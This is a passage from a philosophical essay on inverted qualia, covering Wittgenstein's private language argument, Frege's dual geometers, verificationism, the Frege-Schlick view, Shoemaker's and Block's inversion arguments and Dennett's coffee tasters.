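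Law replies that the first people to speak had no existing language to rely on either. They somehow started a public language, so a private one might have started in the same way. The diarist is better off than they were because she already speaks English. She can decide that "S" names the hue and should be about as broad as "red". Wittgenstein had already objected to this move. He says that "sensation", "has" and "something" are words of the common language, so she can't use them to explain a sign that only she could understand. The same applies to "hue". But explaining "S" with public words makes it less private without making it meaningless. Other people would know that "S" names a quale of hue, just not which one, and believers in qualia don't need a more private word than that.

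Garrett states the argument in terms of right and wrong alone. In any possible language, there must be a difference between what is right and what seems right. A private language has no such difference, so a private language is impossible. He objects that Wittgenstein supports only the weaker claim that the diarist cannot draw the difference herself. Some critics call it verificationist to infer from this that there is no difference. Garrett thinks the inference barely deserves the name, because it would be strange to believe in a distinction of meaning that a language's only speaker could never draw.

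He doubts even the weaker claim, because of a suggestion by the philosopher Crispin Wright. Suppose the diarist names many sensations and finds that S1, S2 and S3 always come in that order. If S3 comes directly after a sensation she called S1, she has a reason to think she misclassified that earlier sensation. A defender of Wittgenstein can say that she is still only checking her own judgements against each other, like someone checking a newspaper against another copy of it. It would be fairer to compare her to someone reading several papers, since her judgements about different sensations could easily have conflicted. Still, her corrections make sense only if her signs already had meanings, so Wright's suggestion weakens step 5 but doesn't show that Monday's ceremony gave her sign a meaning.

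Law uses his example of a prisoner to argue against the demand for a check. After a year, about half the pages have marks on them, and the prisoner begins to wonder whether he has been marking the days with rats or the days without. He wrote no explanation and told nobody, so there may be nothing that could settle it. Even so, if his rule was to mark the days with rats, he made a mistake whenever he marked a day without them. Law concludes that a rule can exist without any means of checking it. One reply is that the prisoner could have written a note inside the cover, whereas no note would have helped the diarist. Law calls this reply gerrymandering, because he sees no independent reason to insist on a possible check once someone has conceded that an actual one is unnecessary.

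A better reply is that there was a fact about whether rats were in the cell, whatever the prisoner thought. It is much less clear that there is a fact about whether Friday's sensation is the same as Monday's, whatever the diarist thinks. Believers in qualia say there is, and that she can get it wrong, as people do when they try to match paint to curtains from memory. Their opponents say nobody has explained what "the same" means here. Neither side can simply assume its answer, and most of the dispute over the diary seems to depend on this question.

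It also affects what Garrett says about languages that are private only by accident. Most philosophers agree that a Crusoe who has been alone all his life could invent names for the trees and mountains on his island. Yet he has only his memory and senses to go on, like the diarist, so an argument that defeats her ought to defeat him. Someone might answer that visitors could learn his language and correct him. Garrett responds that this assumes what it should prove, that only learnable languages have a right and a wrong. Garrett adds that if Crusoe speaks a language, he does so because of facts about himself and his world, not because of visitors who never come. This is persuasive, but the mention of Crusoe's world spoils the parallel, because he can walk back to the mountain while the diarist cannot go back to Monday's sensation. Garrett's case counts against any version of the argument that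 requires a second person, but it counts less against the version about whether the diarist has anything to be right about.

### Kripke and the community

In a 1982 book, Saul Kripke argued that Wittgenstein's real case against a private language lies in his earlier remarks on rules, and that it makes other people essential to meaning. Remark 201 states the paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because any course of action can be made to accord with it. If a woman has never added numbers above a thousand, her sums so far fit the ordinary rule for addition, but they also fit a rule that gives the ordinary answer for numbers up to a thousand and the answer 5 for any larger numbers. Kripke's Wittgenstein holds that no fact about her makes it true that she meant the ordinary rule. Other people may still say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs.

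On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, the diarist doesn't mean anything by "S", because nobody else uses it and so nobody can test her use of it. Invert passes every test for "red" that Nonvert passes, so on this reading she means red by it, whatever her qualia are.

Ayer's worry about memory would make the argument count against public language too. Kripke's version is meant to avoid this. Wright (1984) notes that its sceptical argument does not depend on verificationism, and that its implication for the private speaker does not extend to a whole community. He nevertheless doubts that Kripke interprets Wittgenstein correctly. The Stanford entry doubts it too, for the good reason that Wittgenstein immediately calls the paradox a misunderstanding. Wittgenstein says there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that is shown in what people do in actual cases. It would also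 be odd for him to spend so many remarks on the diary if the need for a community had already ruled it out.

Ayer's solitary speaker is the obvious counterexample. Rhees denied that such a man would be speaking. The man might make the sounds of a question, but Rhees held that asking questions gets its sense from what people do with one another, and that a man "cannot speak a language unless it is spoken by others". Wittgenstein's manuscripts allow for a solitary speaker, as the caveman example shows. Peter Hacker, whom Munz quotes, concludes from them that Wittgenstein required regularity in the use of signs but not several users. The Stanford entry offers a compromise by comparing language to chess, which is essentially a game for two even though people can play against themselves, provided that this is not the standard case. That may save the claim that language is essentially social, but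 not Kripke's account of meaning. If even one exceptional Crusoe means something by his words, meaning them can't consist in agreement with other people.

Garrett also objects that a whole community might be mistaken. Colour examples partly support him. A street full of people can be wrong about the colour of a jumper under a yellow lamp, but if everyone permanently began to call lemons "green", the word would probably have changed its meaning. Wittgenstein could accept this, since he denied that human agreement decides what is true. He says that people agree in the language they use, and that what they say in it is true or false.

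### Red, a private colour chart and the beetle

In remark 272 Wittgenstein describes a case much like Locke's, saying that if experience is private, red might give some people one sensation and other people a different one, although nobody could verify this. Readers have sometimes taken him to endorse this possibility. David Stern, in *Wittgenstein on the Inverted Spectrum*, argues from the context that Wittgenstein is only drawing a consequence of the view he is attacking, that experience is private.

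In the next remark Wittgenstein considers what "red" would then mean. It might mean something known to everyone, in which case each person ought to have another word for his own sensation. Or it might mean both something known to everyone and, for each person, something known only to him. Wittgenstein thinks both proposals misdescribe what people do. Someone who looks up and exclaims how blue the sky is doesn't feel that the blue belongs to him alone, and if he points, he points at the sky. The opponent protests that he surely knows how green looks to him. Wittgenstein asks what use he has in mind for the sentence, and compares him to a man who says he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head. The man isn't wrong about his height, but laying his hand there doesn't measure it.

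In a 1937 passage translated by Stern, Wittgenstein makes the same point with a private colour chart. In his example, everyone is born with a board of colour samples that nobody else sees. As a child learns each colour word, he writes it beside one of the samples, and from then on he consults the board whenever he names a colour. He uses the words exactly as other people do, but it turns out that he has written "red" beside the green sample. Wittgenstein asks why the board should decide whether he meant green all along, when nobody ever used it to decide what he meant. One could call the board irrelevant, or allow two uses of "the colour he meant", but there was no misunderstanding.

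The story strongly supports premise 2. Everyone who asked this man for red paint got red paint, and it would be perverse to tell them that he had been talking about green. But the story does not support the conclusion that the supposition of swapped colours is empty. This man's board differs from his neighbour's, and the reader understands how. Wittgenstein's defenders can answer that the reader understands this because boards are public objects, which somebody could turn round and look at. The example cannot settle whether experiences are like the boards in the relevant way.

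Wittgenstein's beetle example, in remark 293, is supposed to show what happens if private experiences are completely hidden. Everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is from looking in their own. Each box might contain something different, or something that constantly changes. Wittgenstein says that if these people still had a use for the word "beetle", they would not be using it to name a thing. He says one can "divide through" by the thing in the box, so that it cancels out, whatever it is.

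The idea of cancelling out comes from arithmetic. The fraction 3*x*/5*x* equals 3/5 for every value of *x* except zero, so anyone can work it out without knowing what *x* is. Likewise, someone could describe when people say "beetle", what they infer from it and how others respond, and the description would be the same whatever the boxes contained. Wittgenstein goes further than the arithmetic allows, since he adds that a box might even be empty, and *x* can't be cancelled if it is zero. Cancelling *x* also doesn't show that it has no value, or that it has the same value in two different fractions. Similarly, the beetle story supports the claim that the contents of the boxes don't contribute to the meaning of "beetle", but not the claim that the boxes have the same contents.

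Wittgenstein's conclusion is also conditional. The object drops out *if* we treat a word for a sensation as the name of an object in a box, and he rejects that treatment without denying the sensation. When his opponent accuses him of making the sensation a nothing, he answers that it is "not a *something*, but not a *nothing* either". Merrill and Jaakko Hintikka even held that Wittgenstein believed there really were private experiences, a thesis that the paper *Philosophical Investigations 293* calls the most surprising and controversial in their book.

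The idea that the beetle could keep changing is harder to defend. Geoffrey Madell (2017), in *Last Rites for the Private Language Argument*, calls the whole argument "multi-layered confusion" and objects that Wittgenstein's remarks on the private object conflict with the principle that like causes have like effects. On those remarks, someone could be hopeless at identifying his sensations, and the link between them and the public world would have to keep shifting so that nobody noticed. If Nonvert's quale on seeing tomatoes changed every morning, and his qualia had any influence on what he said, he ought to mention the change. For his speech to stay the same, something else would have to change every morning to compensate exactly.

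Madell's objection is convincing against the changing beetle as a picture of real experience. Wittgenstein could reply that he only supposes the word's use stays the same, without predicting that it would, and asks what the word then means. The objection also doesn't count against Locke's two men, because the difference between them is lifelong and constant. Each learned "blue" with whatever idea violets gave him, much as the agents P and Q each linked "bo" with its own state for red, so their speech can continue to agree without a daily miracle.

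### From the meaning of "red" to the experience of red

If the argument works, "red" does not get its meaning from a private sample, and Invert and Nonvert can mean the same thing by it. Concluding that no private difference between them is possible, or that talk of one is empty, requires the further premise that such talk could get its sense only from a private sample. On that premise, to talk about the difference, someone would have to point inwardly at a quale, call it "this", and suppose that another person has or lacks *this*.

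Several of Wittgenstein's followers accept the further premise or something close to it. Philippa Foot wrote in 1982 that, on Wittgenstein's view, when we try to state the hypothesis we only think we understand the words. Stern agrees, and although he allows that genes or age might make people's colour vision vary, he thinks the proposal that someone with a normal eye and brain might have different qualia comes from picturing the mind as a separate realm. He is even reluctant to say that Wittgenstein reduces the hypothesis to absurdity, because nobody can derive a contradiction from something he does not understand. John Canfield makes a similar complaint about Ned Block. Canfield says that people find it easy to imagine that one person's red is another's blue because they already think of the red and blue they see as mental things that each person has.

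Block and Sydney Shoemaker reject this step. Shoemaker argued that Wittgenstein's own example of a man who wakes to find red and blue exchanged provides the materials for a reply to Wittgenstein, and Block has defended that reply at length. Neither needs a private language to state his view, because they can compare how tomatoes look to Invert with how cucumbers look to Nonvert using only public words.

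Some arguments against private objects make it easier to say that two people's colour sensations differ. Garrett rejects the diary argument but prefers one he finds in John Cook. People assume that two people's headaches, however similar, can never literally be the same headache, and so that each person's is his alone. Cook compares this to insisting that a son with exactly his father's build has only a similar build and not the same one. On Cook's view, a sensation is no more a private object than a build is. If he is right, a private language has nothing to be about. But a son can also have a different build from his father. By the same reasoning, if Nonvert and his neighbour can have the same sensation when they look at a tomato, it is hard to see why Nonvert and Invert could not have different ones.

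Wittgenstein may not have thought that a sentence must be testable to make sense. Munz quotes Peter Geach's report of Wittgenstein's lecture remarks on Lytton Strachey's description of Queen Victoria's dying thoughts. Nobody could check the description, but in Geach's report Wittgenstein expressly denied that this made it meaningless. It got its meaning from its connection with the wider practice of describing people's thoughts, as a chess move sketched on a scrap of paper gets its meaning from its connection with the game. Notes taken at the lectures make him sound less sure, and in Geach's own notes he says the description as it stands has no use at all. If he did think it had a meaning, believers in inversion can ask why talk of swapped colours should not get its meaning in the same way from the practice of comparing how things look and taste.

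Wittgenstein would probably answer that a phrase that makes sense in one setting may not make sense in another. Knowing what "it is five o'clock here" means does not give us an understanding of "it is five o'clock on the sun", because the time of day at a place depends on the sun's position in the sky there, and the sun has no position in its own sky. "The same experience" might similarly lack meaning when applied to the experiences of two people. But it is much harder to say what is missing in the case of Invert and Nonvert, other than a way of finding out whether their experiences are the same.

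## Whether a difference that no test could reveal can be stated

If the supposition about Invert and Nonvert lacks only a way of being tested, its critics need a reason to think that an untestable difference cannot be stated. The German logician Gottlob Frege described such a difference in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), using geometry instead of colour. He wanted to show that arithmetic is objective, meaning that it obeys laws and that people can judge it and put it into words. He thought that people cannot communicate what they can only picture or sense.

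### Frege's two geometers

Frege imagined two rational beings who can picture only what projective geometry deals with, such as three points on a line. This geometry ignores lengths and angles, and any two lines in a plane meet, if necessary at a point "at infinity". Whatever one being pictures as a point, the other pictures as a plane, and vice versa. When the first pictures the line joining two points, the second pictures the line where two planes cross.

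They never discover this because of a principle called duality. If we take any theorem of three-dimensional projective geometry and exchange "point" with "plane" and "lies on" with "passes through", the result is also a theorem. The proofs match step by step as well:

| | Theorem | Dual theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Two different lines that pass through one point lie in one plane. | Two different lines that lie in one plane pass through one point. |
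| Given | Lines *l* and *m* pass through point O. | Lines *l* and *m* lie in plane ω. |
| Choose | Take another point A on *l* and another point B on *m*. | Take another plane α through *l* and another plane β through *m*. |
| Combine | O, A and B are not all on one line, so exactly one plane passes through all three. | ω, α and β do not all pass through one line, so exactly one point lies on all three. |
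| Conclude | That plane contains O and A, so it contains *l*. It contains O and B, so it contains *m*. | That point lies on ω and α, so it is on *l*. It lies on ω and β, so it is on *m*. |

If the first being reads out the left-hand proof, the second pictures what the right-hand column describes and agrees with every line. They might disagree about which figures are beautiful, but Frege says this would not be conclusive evidence that their mental pictures differ. He concludes that "point" has an objective meaning for both of them, provided that this meaning excludes the peculiarities of their mental pictures.

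The example is more exact than Locke's flowers, because mathematicians can prove that the exchange preserves every theorem, whereas the solid of human colours is asymmetrical. Frege thinks that the difference between the two beings cannot be communicated, yet he has just told his readers what it is. He can do so because he uses "point" and "plane" for what each being pictures, which neither being could do when talking to the other. His critics can reply that, with colour, nobody can describe both people's experiences from outside.

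Frege says much the same about "white". The word makes people think of a certain sensation, but when they call snow white they usually mean a quality of the snow, which they recognise by that sensation in ordinary daylight. In coloured light the sensation changes, but they still say that the snow is white and only appears red. Even a colour-blind man can speak of red and green, because he knows that other people distinguish them or because he can do a physical experiment. A simple sorting test would expose him, unlike the geometers, but his case shows that speakers can share a word without sharing the sensation.

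Frege is quite cautious in these remarks, writing that a colour word "often" signifies an objective quality and not the sensation, "which we cannot know to agree with anyone else's". This is a claim about knowledge, and it was only in a later essay, "The Thought" (1918), that he called it nonsensical to ask which colour impressions a colour-blind companion gets from strawberries and their leaves.

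### From untestable to meaningless

Moritz Schlick led the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists who developed logical positivism, and A. J. Ayer introduced their ideas to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). The verificationist case against inversion can be put like this:

1. A statement about the world has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it.
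2. The only observations that could bear on whether Invert's and Nonvert's qualia differ are of what they say and do, or of their bodies.
3. They would say and do the same things whether or not their qualia differed.
4. Observations of their bodies, including their brains, would help only if somebody already knew which qualia go with which bodily states in different people.
5. Nobody could find that out without first comparing two people's qualia.
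6. So no possible observation would count for or against the statement that their qualia differ, and the statement has no meaning.

Step 3 is true by the definition of an undetectable inversion. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer holds a related view about real experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks behavioural methods can reveal how a person's qualia are related to each other but not what they are like in themselves. This limit on behavioural methods does not imply that there is nothing more to qualia than their relations.

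Steps 4 and 5 are easier to doubt. Philosophers who treat biological similarity as evidence of mental similarity do not claim to have compared any two people's experiences directly. If similar brains count even slightly in favour of similar qualia, then a marked difference between Invert's brain and Nonvert's would count slightly against, which is all step 1 requires. If a verificationist required conclusive proof instead, scientific laws would be meaningless too, because no number of observations conclusively proves one. Ayer rejected the stricter requirement for this reason.

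The verification principle may also be meaningless by its own standard, because no observation seems to count for or against it. If it is a claim about which statements people understand, it is probably false, since people seem to understand many statements that they have no idea how to test. Ayer later said that he intended it as a definition, which saves it from being meaningless but leaves other people free to define "meaning" differently.

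Another objection is that whether it rained on a particular hillside one Jurassic morning is a matter of fact, even if no trace is left. Verificationists can answer that somebody standing there would have got wet, so the observation was possible although nobody made it. Believers in inversion may then ask why they can't also imagine an observer placed to have Invert's experience and then Nonvert's. Verificationists would probably reply that any experiences this observer had would be her own. That may be true, but the reply depends on a theory of experience as well as the verification principle.

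What people can test also changes over time. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody could ever learn what the stars are chemically made of, and within about thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight. The claim that stars contain iron made sense before anyone could test it. Verificationists therefore usually speak of tests that are possible in principle. But it is hard to be sure that no test could ever bear on a comparison of qualia. The definition of an undetectable inversion rules out tests of what people say and do, but not every discovery about their brains.

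Premise 3 of the original argument is a more modest principle, confined to words in a public language, that what makes no difference to a word's use contributes nothing to its meaning. It doesn't fail its own standard, because it sets no condition on which statements are meaningful, and it has everyday support from how children learn words and how translators work. Future tests don't threaten it much either. If a brain scan showed that Invert's colours were swapped, her neighbours would conclude that tomatoes look different to her, but hardly that she had been calling tomatoes green all her life.

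The rain example doesn't refute the modest principle, but it shows why the principle can't be applied to whole statements. People learn the word "rain" from rain they can see and then use it for rain that nobody saw. The principle allows them to extend talk of how things look and taste in the same way.

### Comparisons that need a frame of reference

Someone can reject verificationism and still accept the Frege-Schlick view. Speaks (2009) explains in *Interpersonal comparisons of phenomenal character* that the view's defenders agree that experiences have qualia and deny only that it makes sense to compare them between people. Robert Stalnaker, who defended the view in "Comparing Qualia across Persons" (1999), thinks that Invert's and Nonvert's experiences can each have a quale without those qualia being either the same or different. This can sound contradictory, but on his account, to describe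 what an experience is like is to describe how it is related to the same person's other experiences, not to ascribe a property that it has on its own.

Stalnaker supports this with two comparisons, with places and with what economists call utility. Liu (2024), in *Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia*, illustrates the first by picturing the universe as a shopping mall. Each floor is a moment in time and each shop is a place. The shops on any one floor have definite positions relative to one another, but the escalators between floors run at every angle and none of them counts as going straight down. "The shop directly below this one" therefore picks out nothing until people agree on an escalator. Likewise, a tomato on a moving train is where it was a minute ago in the carriage's frame of reference but not in the ground's. On Stalnaker's view of qualia, each person is like a floor.

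Utilities are numbers that represent how strongly a person prefers some things to others. Suppose Ann's are 0 for tea, 2 for coffee and 3 for cocoa. This means that she is indifferent between a coffee and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of cocoa and a one-third chance of tea, because ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 0 = 2. If we multiply all her numbers by ten, or add five to each, they represent her choices equally well, and the step from tea to coffee is still twice the step from coffee to cocoa. Suppose Bob's numbers for the same drinks are 0, 1 and 4. Which of them seems to gain more from switching from tea to coffee depends on the scales we use. Ann's step is 2 and Bob's is 1, but if we multiply Bob's numbers by ten, his step becomes 10. Their choices fit either scale equally well, so we can't tell from their choices alone who gains more.

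Now take two people who experience only four hues, arranged in a circle as red, yellow, green and blue. Neighbouring hues are one step apart and opposite hues are two. We could match one person's red with the other's red, yellow with yellow and so on. Or we could give one circle half a turn, which matches red with green and yellow with blue. Both matchings preserve every distance. Stalnaker would say that there is no further fact about which is correct, and he could still accept that plenty of untestable statements about Jurassic weather are true.

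Tomatoes look red to most people, and it obviously makes sense to say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a defender of the Frege-Schlick view must therefore deny that having the relevant quale is the same as having an experience of something looking red.

Some positivists had a similar idea. Schoettle (2009), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Inverted Spectrum*, argues that a belief in structure mattered more to Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach than verificationism did. They thought relations of similarity and difference were fundamental to the meaning of colour words. For Reichenbach, to judge the colour of something is just to judge that it resembles something seen earlier.

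Schoettle defends this with a story about a man called Perry, whose days are all alike. Every morning, aliens alter the connection between his eyes and his brain so that each colour produces the signal that its opposite produced the day before. The part of Perry's brain that stores colours passes on to the rest only whether signals match or differ. Each morning Perry says that the sky has changed colour again, and Schoettle argues that Perry is right about how it looks to him. Yet the wiring is so symmetrical that a full physical description of Perry and his surroundings on one day is equally true of the next. If so, the change is in how today's sky compares with yesterday's, and no separate fact about Perry today makes the sky look blue to him rather than yellow.

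Perry shows how a creature could judge colours by relations alone. He is less useful as an argument against qualia, because Schoettle deliberately avoids claiming that he has any. A believer in qualia could say that if Perry has them, they are the same every morning and he is wrong about the change. Human colour memory may also be nothing like his.

### Whether the comparison stops at one person

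The examples of places and utilities show that the Frege-Schlick view is coherent, but not that it is true of qualia. Physicists do without absolute rest because the laws of motion work equally well without it. Even in physics, the step from "no observable difference" to "no difference" takes some argument. Liu thinks that inverted qualia differ no more than two choices of coordinates do, but grants that a similar step in general relativity does not strictly follow from the observations.

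Stalnaker's more direct argument comes from a paradox that he found in Sydney Shoemaker's work. Speaks traces the paradox to the assumptions that comparisons of qualia within one person depend on what that person can tell apart, and that comparisons between people depend on the physical states that underlie their qualia.

Comparing experiences by physical state can conflict with comparing them by what a person can tell apart. In a simplified case, Ann's experience of red depends on brain state X on Monday and on brain state Y on Tuesday, but her memory has changed to match, so she can't tell the difference. Bob's experience of red always depends on X and Carol's always depends on Y. If we go by physical states, Ann's quale is the same as Bob's on Monday and the same as Carol's on Tuesday, while Bob's and Carol's are different. If we go by what Ann can tell apart, her quale has not changed.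 These results can't all be true. Stalnaker takes the paradox as a reason to give up comparing qualia between people.

Speaks suggests giving up the assumption about physical states instead. People have a clear grasp of how an experience seems to them at a given moment, even if they find it hard to describe. For somebody else's experience to have the same quale, it would have to seem *this* way. Whether it would also depend on the same brain state is a separate question.

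Anyone persuaded by Wittgenstein's diary example will object that "this" only points inward. But Stalnaker can't easily make that objection, because he accepts comparisons within one person. If Ann can sensibly wonder whether tomatoes will look *this* way to her tomorrow, he needs to explain why she can't sensibly wonder whether they look this way to Bob. His best answer is probably that Ann's memory connects her experiences on different days, and nothing like it connects hers with Bob's.

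Shoemaker denies that the line can be drawn there, because he thinks that if a swap is possible within one person, a difference must be possible between two people. He returned to the dispute in "The Frege-Schlick view", a chapter in Thomson and Byrne (2006), *Content and modality*. Ned Block also starts from a case that his opponents accept. In *Wittgenstein and Qualia*, Block (2007) argues that once followers of Wittgenstein accept the kind of inversion that Wittgenstein allowed, they can no longer object to the kind he rejected.

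Physical duplicates are another problem for Stalnaker. Suppose Nonvert is looking at a tomato, and his atom-for-atom double is looking at one exactly like it. Many philosophers believe that the two must have the same qualia. On the Frege-Schlick view, this belief is neither true nor false. A defender could say that it is natural to treat duplicates' qualia as the same by convention, just as people measure speed relative to the ground without thinking the ground is absolutely at rest. This is consistent, but few people would agree that it is only a convention whether their double's headache feels like theirs.

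### Whether qualia can have names

Block thinks that if comparisons between people make sense and inversion is possible, phrases of public language such as "looking red" express how an experience represents things, not its quale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that even a name coined for a quale would fail to refer to it.

Humbert is a competent speaker with normal colour vision, and nobody in his community has inverted qualia. He and his neighbours introduce the name "Q" for the quale common to experiences of ripe tomatoes, strawberries and so on. Now imagine another community, where inversion is common. Invert and Nonvert live there, and Nonvert's qualia are like Humbert's. This community introduces "Q" in exactly the same way. Let "Humbert's quale" stand for the quale that Humbert has when he sees red things. The argument then runs:

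1. "Q" as Invert uses it and "Q" as Nonvert uses it refer to the same thing, if they refer at all.
2. As Invert uses it, "Q" does not refer to Humbert's quale.
3. So as Nonvert uses it, "Q" does not refer to Humbert's quale either.
4. "Q" as Humbert uses it and "Q" as Nonvert uses it refer to the same thing, if they refer at all.
5. So as Humbert uses it, "Q" does not refer to Humbert's quale.

Since Humbert could be any of us, the names that philosophers give to qualia would not refer to qualia.

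Step 1 is plausible because Invert and Nonvert speak the same language and learned "Q" in the same way, but the philosopher Michael Tye rejects it. One way to reject it is to treat "Q" like "my home town", which different people can use to refer to different places without misunderstanding each other. Step 2 is hard to deny, because Invert doesn't have Humbert's quale when she looks at tomatoes.

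Step 4 is the weakest. It assumes that a name introduced where nobody is inverted is no better at picking out a quale than one introduced where inversion is common, because both communities use "Q" in the same way. But whoever introduces "Q" takes for granted that ripe tomatoes give people much the same quale. It isn't surprising if the name fails in Invert's community, where this is false, but Byrne asks why it shouldn't succeed in Humbert's, where it is true.

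The history of jade supports his answer. Until 1863, people used the word for what they took to be one kind of stone. The French chemist Alexis Damour then showed that they had been applying it to two minerals, now called jadeite and nephrite. If there had only ever been nephrite, they could have used "jade" in the same way, and it would have named a single mineral. So whether a word names one kind of thing can depend on facts its users have not discovered.

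The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of step 4 in its notes. According to this defence, Humbert must know which quale "Q" refers to in order to understand it. But his neighbours' behaviour can't show him that they have the same quale as he does. If he has no other evidence, he doesn't know that "Q" refers to that quale, so he doesn't understand "Q".

This seems to ask too much of him. People understood "gold" long before anyone could show that it was a single element. A defender of the reply might point out that chemists eventually found a test for gold, whereas there may never be one for qualia. But that defence again relies on the lack of a test, and the argument was supposed to show, without assuming verificationism, that qualia can't be named. The Frege-Schlick view is a more serious obstacle to Byrne's answer. If comparing different people's qualia makes no sense,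 then neither does saying that nobody in Humbert's community is inverted, and the difference between the two communities disappears. The argument then fails too, because it assumes that difference from the start.

Even if every premise were true, speakers could still refer to qualia. Step 5 uses the description "Humbert's quale", which must refer to something if step 5 is true. At most, qualia would lack simple names, and speakers would have to pick them out by description. Comparing Invert's experience of tomatoes with Nonvert's experience of cucumbers doesn't even require the word "quale", so it doesn't depend on that word having a meaning. Someone might try to extend the argument to the word, helped by Wittgenstein's suggestion that the beetle's box could be empty, but the comparison would only require that comparisons between people make sense.

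## From a change in one person to a difference between two

In "The Inverted Spectrum" (1982), Sydney Shoemaker argues for comparing qualia between people. He bases his argument on an example from Wittgenstein's lecture notes of the 1930s, in which red and blue swap overnight for one man.

### The morning the coals looked blue

When the man reports the change, his friends answer that it must look strange. He agrees, and says that the glowing coals look cold and the clear sky looks warm. Wittgenstein thinks we would be inclined to say that this man sees red where we see blue. We would also say that we know what he means by "red" and "blue", because he has always used these words as we do.

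His friends have plenty of evidence that colours now look different to him. Yesterday he called the coals red and today he calls them blue, although nobody else notices a change. He is surprised, which he probably wouldn't be if he had only mixed up two words, and his remarks about cold and warmth fit his remarks about colour. If his friends showed him paint samples and asked which one looks the way his red front door looked last week, he would pick a blue one. Having him sort things by colour wouldn't reveal the change, because red socks still look like other red socks to him. All the evidence depends on his remembering how things looked and still using the words with yesterday's meanings.

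Stern quotes a later passage from the same notes, in which Wittgenstein asks why this should not always be the case if it can happen at all. He worries that the idea of seeing red "loses its use if we can never know" whether other people see something utterly different. He wonders whether to say it can happen only in a limited number of cases, and calls the situation very serious.

Shoemaker thought that if colours could change their look for one person, they could also look different to two people. Suppose that the colours seen by one man, called Fred in Stern's retelling, swap at noon on Tuesday, while Nonvert's don't. Tomatoes then look different to Fred in the morning and the afternoon, but the same to Nonvert all day. How they look to Nonvert can't match both, so Fred must differ from Nonvert in the morning, in the afternoon or all day. Shoemaker asks why two people who can differ for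 an afternoon couldn't differ for a lifetime.

### Four steps

The last move in the story of Fred is too quick. Fred's friends can tell that something happened on Tuesday, but nobody can tell that an undetectable inversion has happened. A longer argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from Shoemaker and from a 1990 paper by Ned Block, tries to fill the gap:

1. An overnight swap in one person is possible, as in Wittgenstein's notes.
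2. If so, it is also possible that the person then relearns the colour words, and calls the coals "red" and the sky "blue" again, while remembering that they used to look very different.
3. If so, it is also possible that the person later forgets how things used to look, and ends up disposed to behave just as if the amnesia had struck without any swap.
4. If so, an undetectable inversion between two people, from birth, is also possible.

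Block's 2007 version, which Stern summarises, follows one person through life. At 18, something crosses the wires in her visual system. She gradually gets used to calling tomatoes "red" again and even comes to think in those terms, but she remembers the change clearly. Then amnesia strikes, and by 60 she remembers nothing from before her fiftieth birthday. With ages filled in and a red–green swap, the story looks like this:

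| Age | How tomatoes look to her | What she calls them | Does she remember a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | As they always have | "red" | No, nothing has changed |
| 18 | As grass looked at 17 | "green" | Yes |
| 40 | As grass looked at 17 | "red" | Yes |
| 60 | As grass looked at 17 | "red" | No |

Other people could check what colour she calls tomatoes and what she remembers, but the argument's critics dispute how tomatoes look to her at 40 and at 60.

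Step 1 assumes only that Wittgenstein's man is right about what happened to him. Step 2 adds that someone can change the words she applies to a colour without changing how the colour looks. The simulated agent P, which linked the word "bo" with its state 1, shows how this could work in a machine. If an engineer crossed P's wires, red chips would begin to produce state 2, and P would misname them until correction linked "bo" with state 2. P would then name chips correctly with its wires still crossed. A person might adapt in the same way, though this leaves open whether her colours would still look as they did just after the swap.

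Step 3 requires the woman to lose her unusual reactions to colours as well as her memories, and requires that nobody remind her of what happened. Glowing coals look cold to Wittgenstein's man. If they still looked cold to the woman at 60, a stranger might notice that something was odd, whatever colour she called them. The lopsided shape of the colour solid also threatens this step. Believers in inversion often reply that another creature's colours could be more symmetrical than ours.

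Step 4 assumes that if one person can reach a condition by age 60, someone else could have been in it from birth. It also assumes that we can sensibly compare her with other people.

Each step is a claim that something is possible, so one suitable case is enough, even if most people's colours would swap back as they adapted. The argument needs even less to show that talk of inversion is meaningful. Each description only has to make sense if the one before it does. A discovery that human brains always undo such a swap would then refute a prediction about the woman without making it meaningless.

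### Two operations with the same result

At 60, the woman calls tomatoes "red" and has no sense that anything is wrong, and perhaps nothing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this to raise a doubt about step 3, and it raises a similar doubt about step 2. At 40, she calls tomatoes "red" without hesitation, just because of how they look to her, yet she seems to recall that they once looked quite different. She might reasonably wonder whether she is misremembering.

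Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, turns these doubts into a general objection that applies even on the first morning. He describes two operations that a malicious surgeon might carry out on a sleeping patient. One reverses the signals in her optic nerve, which on the usual account swaps her qualia. The other reverses only the memory links she uses to compare today's colours with earlier ones. After either operation, she wakes up and says that the grass has turned red. She can't tell by introspection whether her qualia have changed or only her memory of them.

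The same difficulty comes up without surgery in Dennett's story of Chase and Sanborn, two tasters who make sure that Maxwell House coffee tastes the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they arrived about six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says that it tastes as it always did, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed, but that the coffee tastes different to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or a later stage of his tasting.

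Either man could be wrong. The coffee may have come to taste different to Chase so gradually that he never noticed, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn may be misremembering, like an adult who returns to a childhood treehouse and finds it much smaller than he expected. Or both taste and standards may have shifted somewhat in each man.

Dennett grants that tests could help. If Chase can't recognise the same coffee twice in a blind tasting a few minutes apart, nobody should trust what he says about how coffee tasted six years ago. If physiologists found damage early in the pathway from Sanborn's tongue, that would support his story. But such evidence is useful only in extreme cases. A person's behaviour depends on both the experience and the reaction to it, so a small change in one is hard to tell from a small change in the other. Chase's own opinion has the same weakness, since it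 is partly a reaction to the taste. Dennett thinks it is usually worse evidence than outside observers could collect.

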